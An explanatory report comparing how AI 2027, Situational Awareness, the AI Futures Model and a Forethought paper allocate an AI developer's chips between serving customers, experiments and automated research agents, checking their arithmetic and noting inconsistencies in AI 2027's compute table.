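# How AI 2027, Situational Awareness and other forecasts model the shift of compute from customers to automated AI research

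## What an AI developer's chips are used for

Companies that develop large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, run them on specialised chips in data centres. Newer chips do more work than older ones, so analysts usually measure a mixed fleet in H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the computing power of one H100, the Nvidia processor that was the industry's standard in 2024. OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the AI industry.

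A developer uses this computing power, or "compute", partly to make better models and partly to run its existing models for paying customers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between the two in 2025.

The split matters for forecasting an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the research faster. These AI researchers need chips to run on. A developer with many customers already has many chips running AI around the clock, and could in principle use them for research instead. So a forecaster has to assume how many chips the AI researchers get, and when.

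### The forecasts and their authors

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of OpenAI's Superalignment team, published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. It is a book-length argument that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work, could arrive by 2027. Lawfare noted that he was also raising money for an investment fund based on the same thesis. In a footnote to his chapter on the intelligence explosion, *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, he estimates the number of automated AI researchers from a few round numbers.

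*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group, is a narrative about a fictional company called OpenBrain. Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, led the work, with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander. AI 2027's *Research* page has five supplements that explain the reasoning behind the story, two of which bear on compute. In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) estimates how many chips the leading company will have and how it will divide them, though he calls the division "a best guess not an informed forecast". In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) combine their own estimates with a simulation to forecast the progression from an AI that codes better than any human to one that surpasses humans at everything.

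The story follows only partly from those calculations. Lifland said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), that the team did most of the compute forecast early and carried it into the scenario, while the takeoff forecast mainly set out reasoning for a story whose dates took a lot of work to change. He added that the team could adjust the compute numbers a bit without changing the story much.

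The same group's later model is a simulation from the start. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), published on 30 December 2025, runs many times with different settings through three stages: AI takes over coding, then it takes over the choice of research directions, then it improves itself without human researchers. It also repairs an omission. The group's earlier model of when AI would take over coding counted only labour as an input to software progress. The new one also counts the chips that experiments need, and that change alone moved the date about a year later. (The group's 2026 scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, is a proposal and not a prediction, as Rodriguez and Cox (2026) point out in their summary of an interview with Kokotajlo.)

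This work builds on two older simulations. Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, presented the first in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023). Readers can run it with their own numbers in Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*. The second, Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), extends Davidson's approach to investment and the wider economy. Both simulations divide research into many tasks and estimate how much more compute it takes to go from automating a fifth of them to automating all of them.

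### Six uses of one fleet

Dean's supplement has the most detailed list of what a developer does with its chips. The table applies that list to an invented fleet of 1,000 chips, and its numbers are not estimates for any real company.

| Use | Chips | What runs on them |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 250 | The long computations that produce a new model |
| Synthetic data | 150 | Existing models, writing material for new models to learn from |
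| Research experiments | 200 | Test trainings and evaluations, many of them small |
| Research agents | 30 | AI systems that do the developer's own research work |
| Serving customers | 350 | Models answering requests from outside the company |
| Monitoring | 20 | Cheaper models checking what the other models read and write |

Training has two parts. In pre-training, a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. In post-training, it practises tasks and gets rewards for doing them well. Post-training uses synthetic data. An existing model produces many attempts at an answer, and a filter keeps the best. Dean guesses that OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote about sixteen tokens (short words or pieces of longer ones) for each one kept.

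The line between training and experiments is less clear than the table suggests. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that the runs behind OpenAI's released models took only about 10% of the $5 billion the company spent on research and development compute in 2024. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. The share was 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, both Chinese developers. OpenAI's accounts list "training" and "research" separately, but outsiders don't know how the company distinguishes them, so Epoch AI adds them together. A published figure for training may therefore include a lot of what Dean would call experiments.

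Research agents are the newest use. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, for instance by writing a program, running it and fixing what fails. Dean assumes that about 1,000 H100s ran agents at OpenAI in 2024, enough for a model to write for about 16 minutes a day for each employee. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, agents in the company's research organisation worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every workday of human labour. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000. Hours and list prices don't convert neatly into chips, but agents' use of compute is no longer negligible.

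Dean's rule of thumb for monitoring assumes that a model using a tenth as much compute per token as the others reads half of their inputs and outputs. Monitoring therefore needs a twentieth as many chips as serving and research agents combined. In the hypothetical fleet, those two uses take 380 chips, so monitoring takes 19.

Three of these uses have different names in different forecasts, so this report uses one name for each. Serving compute is the 350 chips that serve customers, which *AI 2027* calls external deployment. Agent compute is the 30 chips that run research agents, which *AI 2027* calls research automation and the AI Futures Model calls automation compute. Experiment compute is the 200 chips that run experiments.

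### Why a serving fleet looks like a reserve of researchers

When a customer asks a chatbot to find the error in a program, chips that hold the model in memory read the request and generate a reply one token at a time. Engineers call this inference. The chips do the same thing when a research agent inside the company has to find an error in the code for an experiment. For the hardware, the only difference is where the request comes from and where the answer goes.

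One loaded model can also handle many separate streams of work at once. Forecasters call each stream a copy, and Dean counts copies by multiplying the number of loaded models by the number of streams each one handles. If every chip in the invented fleet runs two copies, 60 copies work as research agents and 700 serve customers. If the developer moved all its serving chips to research, it would have 760 agents, nearly thirteen times as many as before, without buying any chips.

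Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimates that in autumn 2025 OpenAI had about 480,000 H100e for running models, enough for roughly 7 million "digital workers" on the tasks that AI could then do. It raises the possibility of concentrating them on AI research, where the leading developers together employed something like 10,000 people. The 90% interval for digital workers runs from 400,000 to about 300 million, while the interval for OpenAI's whole fleet of chips runs only from 800,000 to 1.4 million H100e. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from converting chips into digital workers.

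Chips that serve customers could also generate synthetic data or do monitoring, since both are inference. Much of post-training is inference too, because a model has to attempt a task before it can be rewarded. Pre-training is harder to move to these chips because it needs a large, tightly connected cluster whose chips constantly exchange results. OpenAI rented its chips from at least three providers in 2024, and Dean doubts they were connected well enough for a larger run than the one he describes. Aschenbrenner sees the same obstacle, but suggests in Situational Awareness that AI researchers might make it possible to train on inference chips by inventing better ways to train across scattered machines.

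Small experiments need few chips. Aschenbrenner points out that the original Transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed only eight for a few days. A fleet built to serve customers can therefore run research agents immediately and small experiments fairly easily, but not the largest training runs. Specialised hardware may make such fleets even less suited to training. Friar, in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*, reports the first measured results for Jalapeño, OpenAI's first custom inference chip. Such a chip should work as well for research agents as for customers, but there is less reason to expect it to suit training.

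OpenAI has published some evidence of how quickly chips can be reassigned. In August 2026 it restricted work on a model called Astra for security reasons, and within a week the number of chips that the affected type of research used for Astra-class models fell by 59%. About 85% of the freed chips went to other models. OpenAI concluded that compute stays "valuable and flexible" under new controls. But all of this reassignment took place within the research organisation, so it doesn't show how readily the company would take chips from paying customers.

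### Three things that "shifting compute" can mean

A claim that a developer will shift compute from customers to research can describe quite different events, and they cost the developer different things.

A shift of compute from customers to research can mean that the customers' share of the fleet falls. Suppose a fleet grows from 1,000 chips to 4,000, and the number serving customers grows from 350 to 800. The customers' share drops from 35% to 20%, even though they have more than twice as many chips. In *AI 2027*, the leading company gives customers a shrinking share of its fleet, while the chips that serve them increase from 75,000 H100s in 2024 to 2 million in 2027.

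It can also mean that customers lose chips. If the fleet stays at 1,000 and the developer moves 100 chips from serving to research agents, agent compute rises from 30 chips to 130 and customers have 100 fewer. OpenAI's closure of its video app Sora, announced in March 2026, looks like an example, though the evidence is mixed. Sora used a lot of compute when every leading developer was short of it for both research and business, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). Boing Boing's *OpenAI pulls plug on Sora after realizing it built a money incinerator* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that the company had to concentrate its compute on "automated researchers and companies". But Tangermann's *Slopped Out* relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI wanted the chips for its coding and enterprise products. On that account, much of the compute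 went from one set of customers to another, and Sora is weak evidence for a shift towards research.

The remaining possibility is that research gets all the new chips. The fleet grows to 4,000, all 3,000 new chips go to research, and serving stays at 350. Service for existing customers doesn't change, but serving's share of the fleet falls below 9% and there is no capacity for new customers. This is probably the easiest way to make a big change quickly, because fleets grow so fast. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. At that rate, about three quarters of the fleet at the end of a year is new, so a developer can greatly change how it divides its chips without reassigning any it already had.

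The forecasts assume that serving chips can run research agents and that the developer is free to limit customers' use of those chips. The first assumption is sound, for the reasons above. The second depends more on money than on technology, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips and revenue from customers helps to pay the rent. Dean's projection avoids this conflict between research and revenue because his leading company takes in $140 billion in 2027, against compute costs of $100 billion. Aschenbrenner's footnote allocates no chips to customers, with half going to experiments and the other half running 100 million AI researchers.

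### From a share to a date

The forecasts differ, but they are built on the same chain of reasoning. The share of a developer's fleet assigned to automated research determines how many chips are available for it, and therefore how many AI agents can run. Those agents speed up research, which brings the next milestone closer.

*AI 2027* calls that factor the AI R&D progress multiplier. Kokotajlo and Lifland define it by comparing two versions of the same company, one that uses AI to speed up its research and one that isn't allowed to. If the company without AI needs five weeks to make the progress that the other makes in one, the multiplier is 5. The definition covers only algorithmic progress, meaning better ways of turning a given amount of compute into capable AI, and neither company may add much compute during the comparison. The multiplier therefore excludes any gains from buying more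 chips. The AI Futures Model calls the same idea "uplift".

In the invented fleet, moving 100 chips from customers to research raises the number of agents from 60 to 260. If research consisted only of writing code, it might go about four times as fast. But the agents' ideas need testing, and all the agents have to share the same 200 experiment chips. Suppose the multiplier on research speed therefore rises only from 1.5 to 2. An advance that would take human researchers a year would then take six months instead of eight.

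*AI 2027* uses a share of compute even earlier in its forecast, to define its first big milestone. An AI counts as a "superhuman coder" only if 5% of the company's compute could run thirty agents for every human researcher, each finishing coding tasks thirty times as fast as the company's best coder. The milestone therefore depends on how much compute the AI needs as well as how good it is, and a company with more chips per researcher could reach it with a model that needs more compute to run.

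## The compute budget in AI 2027

OpenBrain, the fictional company in *AI 2027*, runs its research agents on 6% of its chips. The figure comes from a table in Dean's compute forecast, which divides a leading AI company's chips among six uses from 2024 to the end of 2027. Dean reconstructed the 2024 column from public reports about OpenAI's budget. The other columns are projections for 2025, 2026 and each quarter of 2027, when the story's AI systems take over research.

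### How the fleet grows

Dean expects the leading company to use an average of 250,000 H100e in 2024 and 15 million in the last quarter of 2027, a sixtyfold increase. Over that period, the world makes more AI chips and the leading company gets a larger share of them.

AI 2027's compute forecast estimates that the world's stock of AI compute grows about 2.25 times a year, from 10 million H100 equivalents in early 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. Better chip designs contribute a factor of 1.35 a year, in line with the historical trend, and higher production contributes a factor of 1.65. The forecast treats the fast memory that AI chips need, and the advanced packaging that joins it to the processors, as the main limits on production. It expects capacity for both to double each year, but discounts that growth because the newest chips are harder to make.

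The leading company's share of this stock rises from about 5% to about 20%, which adds a factor of roughly 1.5 a year, so its compute grows by a factor of 3.4 a year. Dean expects the share to rise because revenue in the tens of billions of dollars persuades Microsoft and Amazon to build data centres for OpenAI and Anthropic, the leading company starts building its own, and smaller users can't keep up. The company's fleet quadruples from 2024 to 2025 and again from 2025 to 2026, then roughly doubles during 2027.

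This part of the forecast has been fairly accurate so far. Dean projected a world stock of 18 million H100e at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, companies had bought roughly 20 million by then and were probably running about 16 million. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) judged compute growth to be "mostly on pace", except possibly for the largest training run.

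### How the company divides it

These are the main rows of Dean's table:

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Q1 2027 | Q2 2027 | Q3 2027 | Q4 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average fleet (H100e) | 250,000 | 1M | 4M | 7M | 9M | 12M | 15M |
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 40% | 30% | 27% | 22% | 20% |
| Synthetic data | 20% | 20% | 20% | 27% | 23% | 22% | 22% |
| Experiments | 4% | 5% | 6% | 14% | 21% | 28% | 35% |
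| Agents | 1% | 3% | 4% | 6% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Serving | 33% | 30% | 28% | 20% | 19% | 18% | 13% |
| Monitoring | 2% | 2% | 2% | 3% | 3% | 3% | 4% |

The scenario has two endings, and the last column belongs to the one in which OpenBrain keeps racing its competitors.

In *AI 2027*, the shares of OpenBrain's compute used for training and serving each fall by 20 percentage points from 2024 to the end of 2027. Of those 40 points, 31 go to experiments, 5 to running AI agents, and 2 each to synthetic data and monitoring. Although the scenario is about AI agents taking over research, most of the compute that OpenBrain shifts goes to testing ideas rather than running the agents that come up with them.

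The serving row has the best outside check, because Sam Altman tweeted in February 2024 that OpenAI was generating 100 billion words a day. Dean assumes that this volume roughly tripled by the middle of the year, then quadrupled when OpenAI released its o1 models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Including the text the models read, he gets an average of about 2 trillion tokens a day. He calculates that 75,000 H100s could handle about that much at a tenth of their theoretical speed. The two figures match, but both contain too many round guesses for the match to be strong evidence.

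He expects the share of compute used to serve customers to start falling as internal work becomes more valuable. In 2027 OpenBrain also delays the release of its best models, because they speed up its own research so much. Customers can't buy those models in the meantime, so the company needs fewer chips for serving.

Training's share of compute stays at 40% through 2026 and then halves. OpenBrain does no large pre-training runs in 2027 and uses nearly all its training compute for further post-training of the large model it pre-trained in 2026. Dean doesn't expect this work to grow as OpenBrain adds chips, partly because post-training in more data centres would require copying the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) to more places where someone could steal them. OpenBrain prioritises agents and experiments for its new chips instead.

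Synthetic data grows in importance along with post-training. Dean explains why its share of compute jumps to 27% in early 2027, but not why it then falls back to 22%.

Compute for experiments grows by far the most, and by the end of 2027 experiments are the largest use of the fleet. Dean argues that once AI systems do most of the research work, there is no shortage of researchers, and the chips for testing their ideas become the bottleneck. He estimates that OpenAI ran experiments on about 10,000 H100s in 2024, enough for a range of small and large tests.

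### Why agents stop at 6%

The agents' share grows quickly at first. In 2024 it covers little more than employees trying out early versions of new models. Dean then expects each employee to run more copies, in more elaborate setups that use more compute per task. By 2026 agents use 4% of the fleet and experiments 6%. The agents' share reaches 6% in the first quarter of 2027 and stays there, while the share for experiments rises from 14% to 35%.

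Dean explains the ceiling in half a sentence, writing that a higher share would cause an "abundance of research labour and lack of experiment compute". He estimates that 6% of the fleet is already enough to run 300,000 copies at the start of 2027, so OpenBrain has plenty of researchers.

This is a good reason for the agents' share not to be 40%, but a much weaker reason for it to be 6%. Suppose that in the last quarter of 2027 OpenBrain doubled the share to 12% and took the chips from experiments. It would have twice as many agents and 17% less experiment compute, so each agent would have about 40% as much experiment compute as before. Whether research would go faster or slower depends on how much agents and experiments each contribute. Dean doesn't calculate that, and nothing in his supplement rules out a share of 3% or 12%.

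The ratio between the two uses does reflect his reasoning. OpenBrain has one and a half experiment chips for every chip that runs agents in 2026, and nearly six at the end of 2027.

### Counting chips instead of shares

Shares are misleading when the fleet grows sixtyfold. Multiplying Dean's shares by his fleet sizes gives the number of H100e for each use:

| | 2024 | 2026 | Q1 2027 | Q3 2027 | Q4 2027 | Growth, 2024 to Q4 2027 |
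|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 100,000 | 1.6M | 2.1M | 2.64M | 3M | 30x |
| Pre-training alone | 60,000 | 640,000 | 210,000 | 130,000 | 150,000 | 2.5x |
| Synthetic data | 50,000 | 800,000 | 1.89M | 2.64M | 3.3M | 66x |
| Experiments | 10,000 | 240,000 | 980,000 | 3.36M | 5.25M | 525x |
| Agents | 2,500 | 160,000 | 420,000 | 720,000 | 900,000 | 360x |
| Serving | 82,500 | 1.12M | 1.4M | 2.16M | 1.95M | 24x |
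| Monitoring | 5,000 | 80,000 | 210,000 | 360,000 | 600,000 | 120x |

Serving compute grows in every period except the last. Between the third and fourth quarters of 2027 it falls by about 210,000 H100e, or 10%, while the whole fleet grows by 3 million. The drop may not be real, because Dean's fleet sizes look rounded to the nearest million and his shares to the nearest percent, and that rounding alone could make a small rise look like a small fall.

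*AI 2027* mostly describes new chips going to research, with hardly any compute taken from customers. The clearest cut is to the company's own pre-training, which drops by two thirds between 2026 and the first quarter of 2027.

Customers lose only the growth they would otherwise have had. If serving had kept its 33% share, it would have nearly 5 million H100e at the end of 2027 instead of just under 2 million. The difference of about 3 million is more than three times what OpenBrain uses to run all its agents. This would probably mean delayed releases, high prices and limits on new business, and existing customers might not notice much.

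It is less clear than Dean suggests that OpenBrain could afford this. He says that serving compute grows roughly in proportion to revenue, and over the whole period it more or less does, with revenue rising 35-fold and serving compute 24-fold. But in the final year revenue triples, from $45 billion in 2026 to $140 billion in 2027, while average serving compute rises only about 1.6 times, from 1.12 million H100e to 1.8 million. OpenBrain's freedom to favour research therefore depends on nearly doubling its revenue per serving chip in the same year that it holds back its best models. This is possible, since Dean expects corporate customers to pay well for AI that can do a remote worker's job, and more efficient models would let each chip do more work.

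The number of chips running agents grows 360-fold. A factor of 60 comes from the larger fleet, and only a factor of 6 comes from the agents' larger share of the fleet. If OpenBrain had kept agents at 1% of its compute, it would still have 150,000 H100e running them at the end of 2027.

Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, also gets a smaller share. Dean assigns it 5% of internal work (synthetic data, experiments and agents together) in 2024 and 3% in 2027. Internal work grows so much that alignment compute still rises from about 3,000 H100e to more than 280,000. Research on making the models more capable gets over 9 million H100e in 2027.

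### A guess between two estimates

The summary of the compute forecast on AI 2027's *Research* page presents the story's "hundreds of thousands of AI research assistants" as the result of two models. One estimates how many chips the world makes, and the other estimates how many copies of an AI a given number of chips can run. Dean labels both parts "uncertain but informed". To get from chips to agents, however, he also has to multiply by the share of the fleet that runs agents. His figure for that share, 6%, comes from the only part of the forecast that he labels a best guess, so his estimate of the number of agents can be no better informed than that guess.

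The shares for 2027 also depend on much of the scenario that they support. Dean describes his estimates of chip production, and of which companies get the chips, as fairly independent of the scenario. The usage table and everything after it are "far more conditional" on the rapid progress that *AI 2027* depicts. For example, OpenBrain puts 35% of its compute into experiments because by then it has AI researchers good enough to use it. The table therefore describes how a company might divide its chips if the scenario came true, and is not evidence that it will.

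The dates are also conditional. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues later clarified that 2027 was their single most likely year for AGI when they published *AI 2027* (2025), and that their median estimates were somewhat later. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up AI research about five months ahead of the scenario's schedule. They now expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows progress. This makes the conditions behind the 2027 columns more plausible, but it provides little evidence about whether a company in those conditions would choose these compute shares.

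### Where the numbers disagree

Several of the table's numbers don't match Dean's explanations of them, and some of the differences are as large as the whole budget for agents.

The table's monitoring share for late 2027 is higher than Dean's rule of thumb implies. The rule sets monitoring at a twentieth of serving and agents combined, which gives 1.7% for 2024 and rounds to the 2% in the table. Because serving's share falls, the rule gives about 1% for the last quarter of 2027, but the table has 4%. The difference is about 450,000 H100e, half the number used to run agents.

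In Dean's table, training compute grows from 2.1 million H100e in the first quarter of 2027 to 3 million in the fourth. This contradicts his footnote, where he writes that training's share falls because he expects the absolute amount of training compute to stay constant that year. If it had stayed constant, training's share in the fourth quarter would be 14%, and OpenBrain would have another 900,000 H100e to use elsewhere, which is as much as the entire agent budget.

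The 2024 figures are also inconsistent. One percent of 250,000 chips is 2,500, but in the text Dean puts agents at 1,000, or 0.4%. With the lower figure, the agents' share rises fifteenfold by 2027 instead of sixfold. For training, he describes 100,000 H100s doing four months of pre-training and the equivalent of another two and a half months of post-training. That averages about 54,000 chips over the year, but the table lists 100,000. Smaller or failed runs may account for some of the difference, but he doesn't say so.

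The spending figures also don't match. Those in the usage table add up to $120 billion for 2027, while Dean's section on finances gives $100 billion. With the higher figure, the company's surplus of revenue over compute costs falls from $40 billion to $20 billion.

The remaining differences are small. Experiments use 15% of the fleet in early 2027 according to the text and 14% according to the table. Serving uses "roughly 30%" in 2024 according to the text and 33% according to the table. The totals for internal work in the second and third quarters of 2027 are one percentage point higher than the sums of their rows, probably because of rounding.

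Despite these uncertainties, the broad pattern holds, with compute for experiments growing enormously and agents still using a small part of the fleet. But a difference of two or three percentage points between this table and another estimate matters little.

### What later work has used

Other forecasters have reused Dean's chip supply estimates without the usage table. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a scenario about Europe's place in AI, starts from the AI Futures Project's projection of global compute but assumes slower growth. The AI Futures Project expected AI data centres to reach 435 gigawatts of power capacity by 2030. Europe 2031 projects about 370 gigawatts by 2031, mainly because of an expected shortage of the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. It then divides the total among the United States, China, Europe and the rest of the world, but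 not among uses such as serving, experiments and agents.

The paper says that the compute forecast doesn't presuppose the AI Futures Project's other predictions about AI progress. That's fair for the part the paper borrowed, though it wouldn't have been for the usage table.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes regulating how AI companies divide their compute. Companies would regularly publish how they use it, and independent auditors would check the figures. Companies would then move compute from research that makes AI more capable to serving customers and safety research. In the paper's example, a company starts with 64% of its compute on capabilities research and 19% on serving customers, and ends with 19% on capabilities research and 51% on customers. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates for a real developer, although the initial 19% for customers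 happens to match Dean's earlier projection for the second quarter of 2027.

The proposal reverses what OpenBrain does in the scenario. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. The disclosures would also give forecasters audited figures for the compute split, which Dean had to guess.

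## Forecasts that use a single fixed share

Dean's table gives OpenBrain's agents 1% of its chips in 2024 and 6% by early 2027. Two other forecasts keep the share fixed. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner gives AI researchers half of a fleet of chips and calculates how many can run on it. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) assume the share stays about the same, without specifying it, and calculate how fast the number of AI researchers grows.

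### From chips to 100 million researchers

Aschenbrenner expects "GPU fleets in the 10s of millions" by 2027 (GPUs are the type of chip that Nvidia sells for AI). He doesn't estimate directly how fast a chip can run a model. In a footnote to Situational Awareness, he works it out from two prices:

1. The fleet has tens of millions of A100-equivalents. The A100 is the Nvidia chip that came before the H100, and he counts an H100 as two to three A100s.
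2. An hour on an A100 costs about $1.
3. OpenAI charges about $0.03 per 1,000 tokens for GPT-4 Turbo, a version of GPT-4, so a dollar buys about 33,000 tokens. An A100 should therefore produce about 33,000 tokens an hour.
4. The whole fleet then produces about a trillion tokens an hour.
5. A person thinks at perhaps 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour. A trillion tokens an hour is therefore the thinking of about 200 million people.
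6. Half the chips go to experiments, which leaves 100 million AI researchers working day and night.

A trillion tokens an hour implies a fleet of 30 million chips. Without rounding, that fleet runs 167 million human-equivalents, and half of it runs 83 million. "Tens of millions" of chips could also mean 10 million, in which case half the fleet would run 28 million researchers, or 90 million, in which case half would run 250 million.

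Aschenbrenner adds that the fleet could generate about as much text every day as there is on the public internet. He gets this daily total by multiplying the same trillion tokens an hour by 24, so it isn't an independent estimate.

Here is the calculation again with other shares of the 30 million chips:

| Share running agents | Chips (A100-equivalents) | Tokens per hour | Human-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
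| 5% | 1.5M | 50 billion | 8.3M |
| 10% | 3M | 100 billion | 17M |
| 50% | 15M | 500 billion | 83M |
| 100% | 30M | 1 trillion | 167M |

The result is proportional to the share, so each chip that the developer gives to research adds 5.6 human-equivalents, no matter how many it has already given. With the 6% share from *AI 2027*, the result would be 10 million.

The two forecasts assume fleets of similar size, if Aschenbrenner's chips all belong to one company. His 30 million A100s equal 10 to 15 million H100e, and Dean gives OpenBrain 12 to 15 million in the second half of 2027. But Aschenbrenner's agents get about eight times as large a share of the fleet.

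### Whose chips they are

Aschenbrenner doesn't say how many companies own the fleet. Situational Awareness' *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, the chapter he cites for his fleet sizes, forecasts total chip supply for the whole world: 5 to 10 million H100e shipped in 2024, tens of millions in 2026 and about 100 million in 2028. He also expects that several companies may have giant clusters. If three rivals split the 30 million chips equally, each could run 28 million researchers on half of its chips, and they presumably wouldn't share their discoveries.

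How plausible Aschenbrenner's 30 million A100s are depends on whether he means the world's chips or a single developer's. Epoch AI counts roughly 20 million H100e worldwide at the end of 2025, equal to 40 to 60 million A100s, so the world total passed 30 million more than a year early. OpenAI's fleet at that time equalled only 3.4 to 5.1 million A100s, and the company would need six to nine times as many to reach 30 million. If its fleet keeps quadrupling every year, it will get there in spring or summer 2027, so the number is plausible for a single leading developer in 2027 only if recent growth continues.

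Giving customers no chips also conflicts with his chapter on chips, in which he expects inference for AI products to take a "strong majority" of GPUs as those products grow. He cites Meta, which had only about 45,000 of its 350,000 H100s in its largest training clusters and used most of the rest for inference. He also argues that revenue will justify the investment, and expects a big technology company to reach an AI revenue run rate of $100 billion a year by about mid-2026. He therefore relies on customers to justify building the fleet but assigns all of it to AI researchers. If customers kept 60% of the chips and the developer split the rest evenly between agents and experiments, it could run 33 million AI researchers instead of 83 million.

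Doing without customers would be expensive. At Aschenbrenner's prices, an AI researcher costs only 18 cents an hour, but 30 million chips cost $30 million an hour, or about $263 billion a year. That fits his forecast that big technology companies will each invest many hundreds of billions of dollars once their AI revenue reaches $100 billion. Investors might well pay it for a year if they expected superintelligence at the end. But Aschenbrenner doesn't make that argument, and his calculation doesn't include a developer's decision to give up its revenue.

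The calculation also gives no date for that decision. He describes a 2027 fleet that is already running the automated researchers. He also expects a period in which AI can do most of a researcher's job but not all of it, and the calculation doesn't show how many chips a developer would take from customers during that period.

### What a token costs

The two prices give a chip's true output only if OpenAI charged customers exactly what its chips cost. If it charged twice its costs, a dollar of chip time would produce about 67,000 tokens, and the fleet could run twice as many researchers as Aschenbrenner estimates. If it sold tokens at a loss, the fleet could run fewer. Aschenbrenner does not adjust for either possibility. A developer that runs agents for its own research pays the cost rather than the price, so any profit margin makes his estimate too low.

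The rental price seems reasonable. Aschenbrenner uses the same $1 an hour elsewhere to estimate that the cluster that trained GPT-4 cost about $500 million, and he gets a similar total from the purchase price of the chips.

A bigger problem is that Aschenbrenner applies a 2024 price to the AI researchers of 2027, which would be much more capable models. Larger models need more computation per token. In another footnote, he argues that better algorithms will roughly offset this.

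Aschenbrenner's argument relies on the Chinchilla scaling laws, a 2022 DeepMind result about how large a model should be for a given amount of training compute. Suppose that effective compute, which counts both extra chips and better algorithms, grows 10,000-fold. Under these laws, model size grows with the square root of effective compute, so the model becomes 100 times larger and each token takes 100 times as much compute. Aschenbrenner attributes about half of the growth, measured in factors of ten, to better algorithms, which is a factor of about 100. If these algorithms make running the model 100 times more efficient, as they do for training, the compute per token stays the same.

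He admits that improvements in training often, but not always, carry over to running models. Some other improvements help only with running them. He also notes that GPT-4 cost less in 2024 than GPT-3 had at its release, and that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro outperformed the original GPT-4 at about a tenth of the price. He concludes that a roughly constant cost "doesn't seem crazy", and this evidence doesn't support a much stronger conclusion.

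If the algorithms in this example cut the compute needed to run a model by a factor of only 10, instead of 100, each token would take ten times as much compute as he assumes. Half the fleet would then run about 8 million researchers, the same number that 5% of the fleet would run if compute per token stayed constant. The assumption about compute per token can therefore change the number of researchers as much as the choice between giving agents 5% of the chips and giving them half.

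Aschenbrenner's defence is that "the exact numbers don't matter that much, beyond a simple plausibility demonstration". This mostly works for his purpose. Even the pessimistic calculation, with both the 5% share and the tenfold cost, leaves 830,000 automated researchers. That is far more than the few hundred human researchers he estimates a leading developer has, or the thousands he guesses it might need in four years' time just to keep up the current rate of progress.

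The defence is weaker where he calls a tenfold speedup conservative because it would come from "a million times more research effort", but the pessimistic version increases the number of researchers only a few thousandfold. The calculation also reaches the same conclusion at 5% and at 50%, so it can't show what a developer gains by moving chips from one use to another.

### A constant share of a growing fleet

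MacAskill and Moorhouse, whose paper the research organisation Forethought published in March 2025, want to know whether AI could produce a century of technological progress in a decade. For that they need to know how fast AI research effort grows. In simplified form, their calculation has three factors:

AI researchers = research share × inference compute × researchers per unit of compute

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that inference compute grows about 2.5 times a year and that each unit of compute can run about 10 times as many equally capable AIs every year. In a footnote, they assume that the share of inference used for research stays roughly constant. A constant share doesn't affect the growth rate, so the number of AI researchers grows 25-fold a year whether the share is 1% or 50%.

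The factor of 2.5 is based on two estimates. The first uses the total computing power of Nvidia's AI chips, which has grown about 2.3 times a year since 2019, and assumes that the split between training and inference doesn't change. The second uses AI companies' revenue, which has grown two to three times a year. A dollar also buys about 1.35 times as much computing power each year, so even the low end of the revenue range gives growth of 2.7 times a year. This second estimate treats customers' spending as a guide to all inference. With a constant research share, it makes research agents grow exactly as fast as sales.

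The factor of 10 comes from prices. In late 2022, OpenAI charged $20 per million tokens for GPT-3.5. Less than three years later, a model that did better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, cost about $0.04. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that doubling effective training compute very roughly halves the cost of running a model at a given level of ability. In their footnotes, an experiment with a simple board game fits this rule, but the Chinchilla laws imply that halving the cost takes four times the effective compute. Since they estimate that effective compute grows tenfold a year, the Chinchilla laws would mean that running costs fall only about threefold each year, and the number of AI researchers would grow about eightfold instead of 25-fold.

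Working with growth rates avoids one of the problems in Aschenbrenner's calculation. A developer's profit margin affects how many tokens a chip appears to produce, but a constant margin doesn't affect how fast that number grows.

It also makes the unknown share much less important. If the true share is a tenth of what someone expected, the number of AI researchers would still reach the expected number in less than nine months at 25-fold growth a year, or in about 13 months at eightfold growth. Aschenbrenner's count, by contrast, would be wrong by a factor of ten.

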